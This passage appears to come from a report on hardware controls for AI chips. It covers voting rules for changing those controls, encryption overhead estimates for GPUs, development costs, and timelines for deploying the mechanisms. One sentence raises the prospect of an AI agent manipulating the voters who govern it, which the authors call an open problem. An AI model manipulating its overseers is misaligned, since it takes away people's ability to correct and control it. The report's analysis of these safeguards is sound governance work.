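Requiring unanimity protects against abuse, but it lets the approver most willing to accept risk decide how strict the rules can become. It could also make a security flaw more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips and then veto any change to the rules, while everyone else remained bound by them.

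If security repairs needed fewer signatures than new restrictions, the signers would still have to agree on what counts as a repair. Otherwise, a majority could pass a restriction at the lower threshold by calling it a repair.

Chandra and colleagues would give the decision to the people an AI agent affects. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)^2 = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units has a strength of 36. The formula favors broad support over wealth, but it requires a reliable way to stop one person from posing as several. The scheme is meant for agents with a defined community and reversible effects, such as one that allocates a city's resources. Even there, the agent might manipulate the voters, which Chandra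 and colleagues call the central open problem.

### What the protection costs

Encryption is one of the few costs with a detailed estimate. Petrie and Aarne's figure of about 3 percent for NVLink assumes 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, on an H100 that can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At 900 gigabytes a second, the share of computing power is

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4 percent.

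| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the rest of the server | 128 | 0.5 percent |
| NVLink, to neighboring GPUs | 900 | 3 percent |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 | 11 percent |

The paper's PCIe formula mistakenly reuses the memory figure of 3,000, but its result of 0.5 percent is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.

For the company's cluster, encrypting NVLink traffic would take the computing power of about 340 chips, and encrypting memory traffic would take about 1,100. An enclosure around each chip and its memory could remove the need to encrypt memory traffic, because the data would stay inside the protected area. An enclosure around a whole group of GPUs could also remove the need to encrypt the NVLink traffic between them.

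These estimates leave out delays, so the real slowdown could be closer to the 10 to 13 percent that Confidential Computing caused in training. A method with less overhead authenticates only a random fraction of the traffic, but it doesn't keep the data secret and would miss some changes.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that buyers would normally accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent, rising to 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent if senior leaders supported it. In their example, using duplicate security components from two rival blocs, so that neither bloc has to trust the other's, might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 percent. An internationally trusted version would therefore probably need strong government backing.

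Developing the technology would be cheap by comparison. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. The project would produce a tamper-evident enclosure, an open-source guarantee processor and automatic checks on declared workloads, but not a tamper-responsive enclosure or a formal proof gate.

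### How soon the parts could be ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
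| Licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation on AI chips | Requires R&D |
| Verified claims from flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Formal proof gates are not among the 20 mechanisms. They would presumably rank no higher than the flexHEG hardware they might run on, since they also need a specification and a proof for each program.

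Part of Ansari's assessment is now out of date. He wrote it before Confidential Computing was tested on eight B200s, though his rating still looks right for a cluster of 10,000 chips. FlashProve and Sable also came later, but neither stops a chip from running an unproven program. An early flexHEG prototype measures power use at high resolution, but it is also far from implementing the combined scheme.

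Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the hardware changes into all leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years. The previous generation would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The new chips would therefore displace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after chip makers start work, or between late 2030 and late 2034 if they started in January 2027. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build by 2030.

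The second period is fairly short because the supply of chips is growing fast. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3 times a year. If every new chip had the controls, chips without them would provide about 19 percent of that computing power after two years and 8 percent after three. The older chips could still do as much work as before, though, and if growth slowed, their share would fall more slowly.

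Adding components to existing servers, such as a new network card, could be faster. Petrie and Aarne estimated that this would take 2 to 4 years if the parts proved easy to integrate. A firmware license could be ready even sooner, but with weaker protection against physical attack.

Ansari warns that waiting is also risky. Governments can demand changes to AI chips because so few companies make the most advanced ones. Experts disagree about how soon China could produce competitive chips in large numbers. If it does so before the controls are ready, other countries could still put the controls on their own chips, but Chinese chips would have them only if China agreed.
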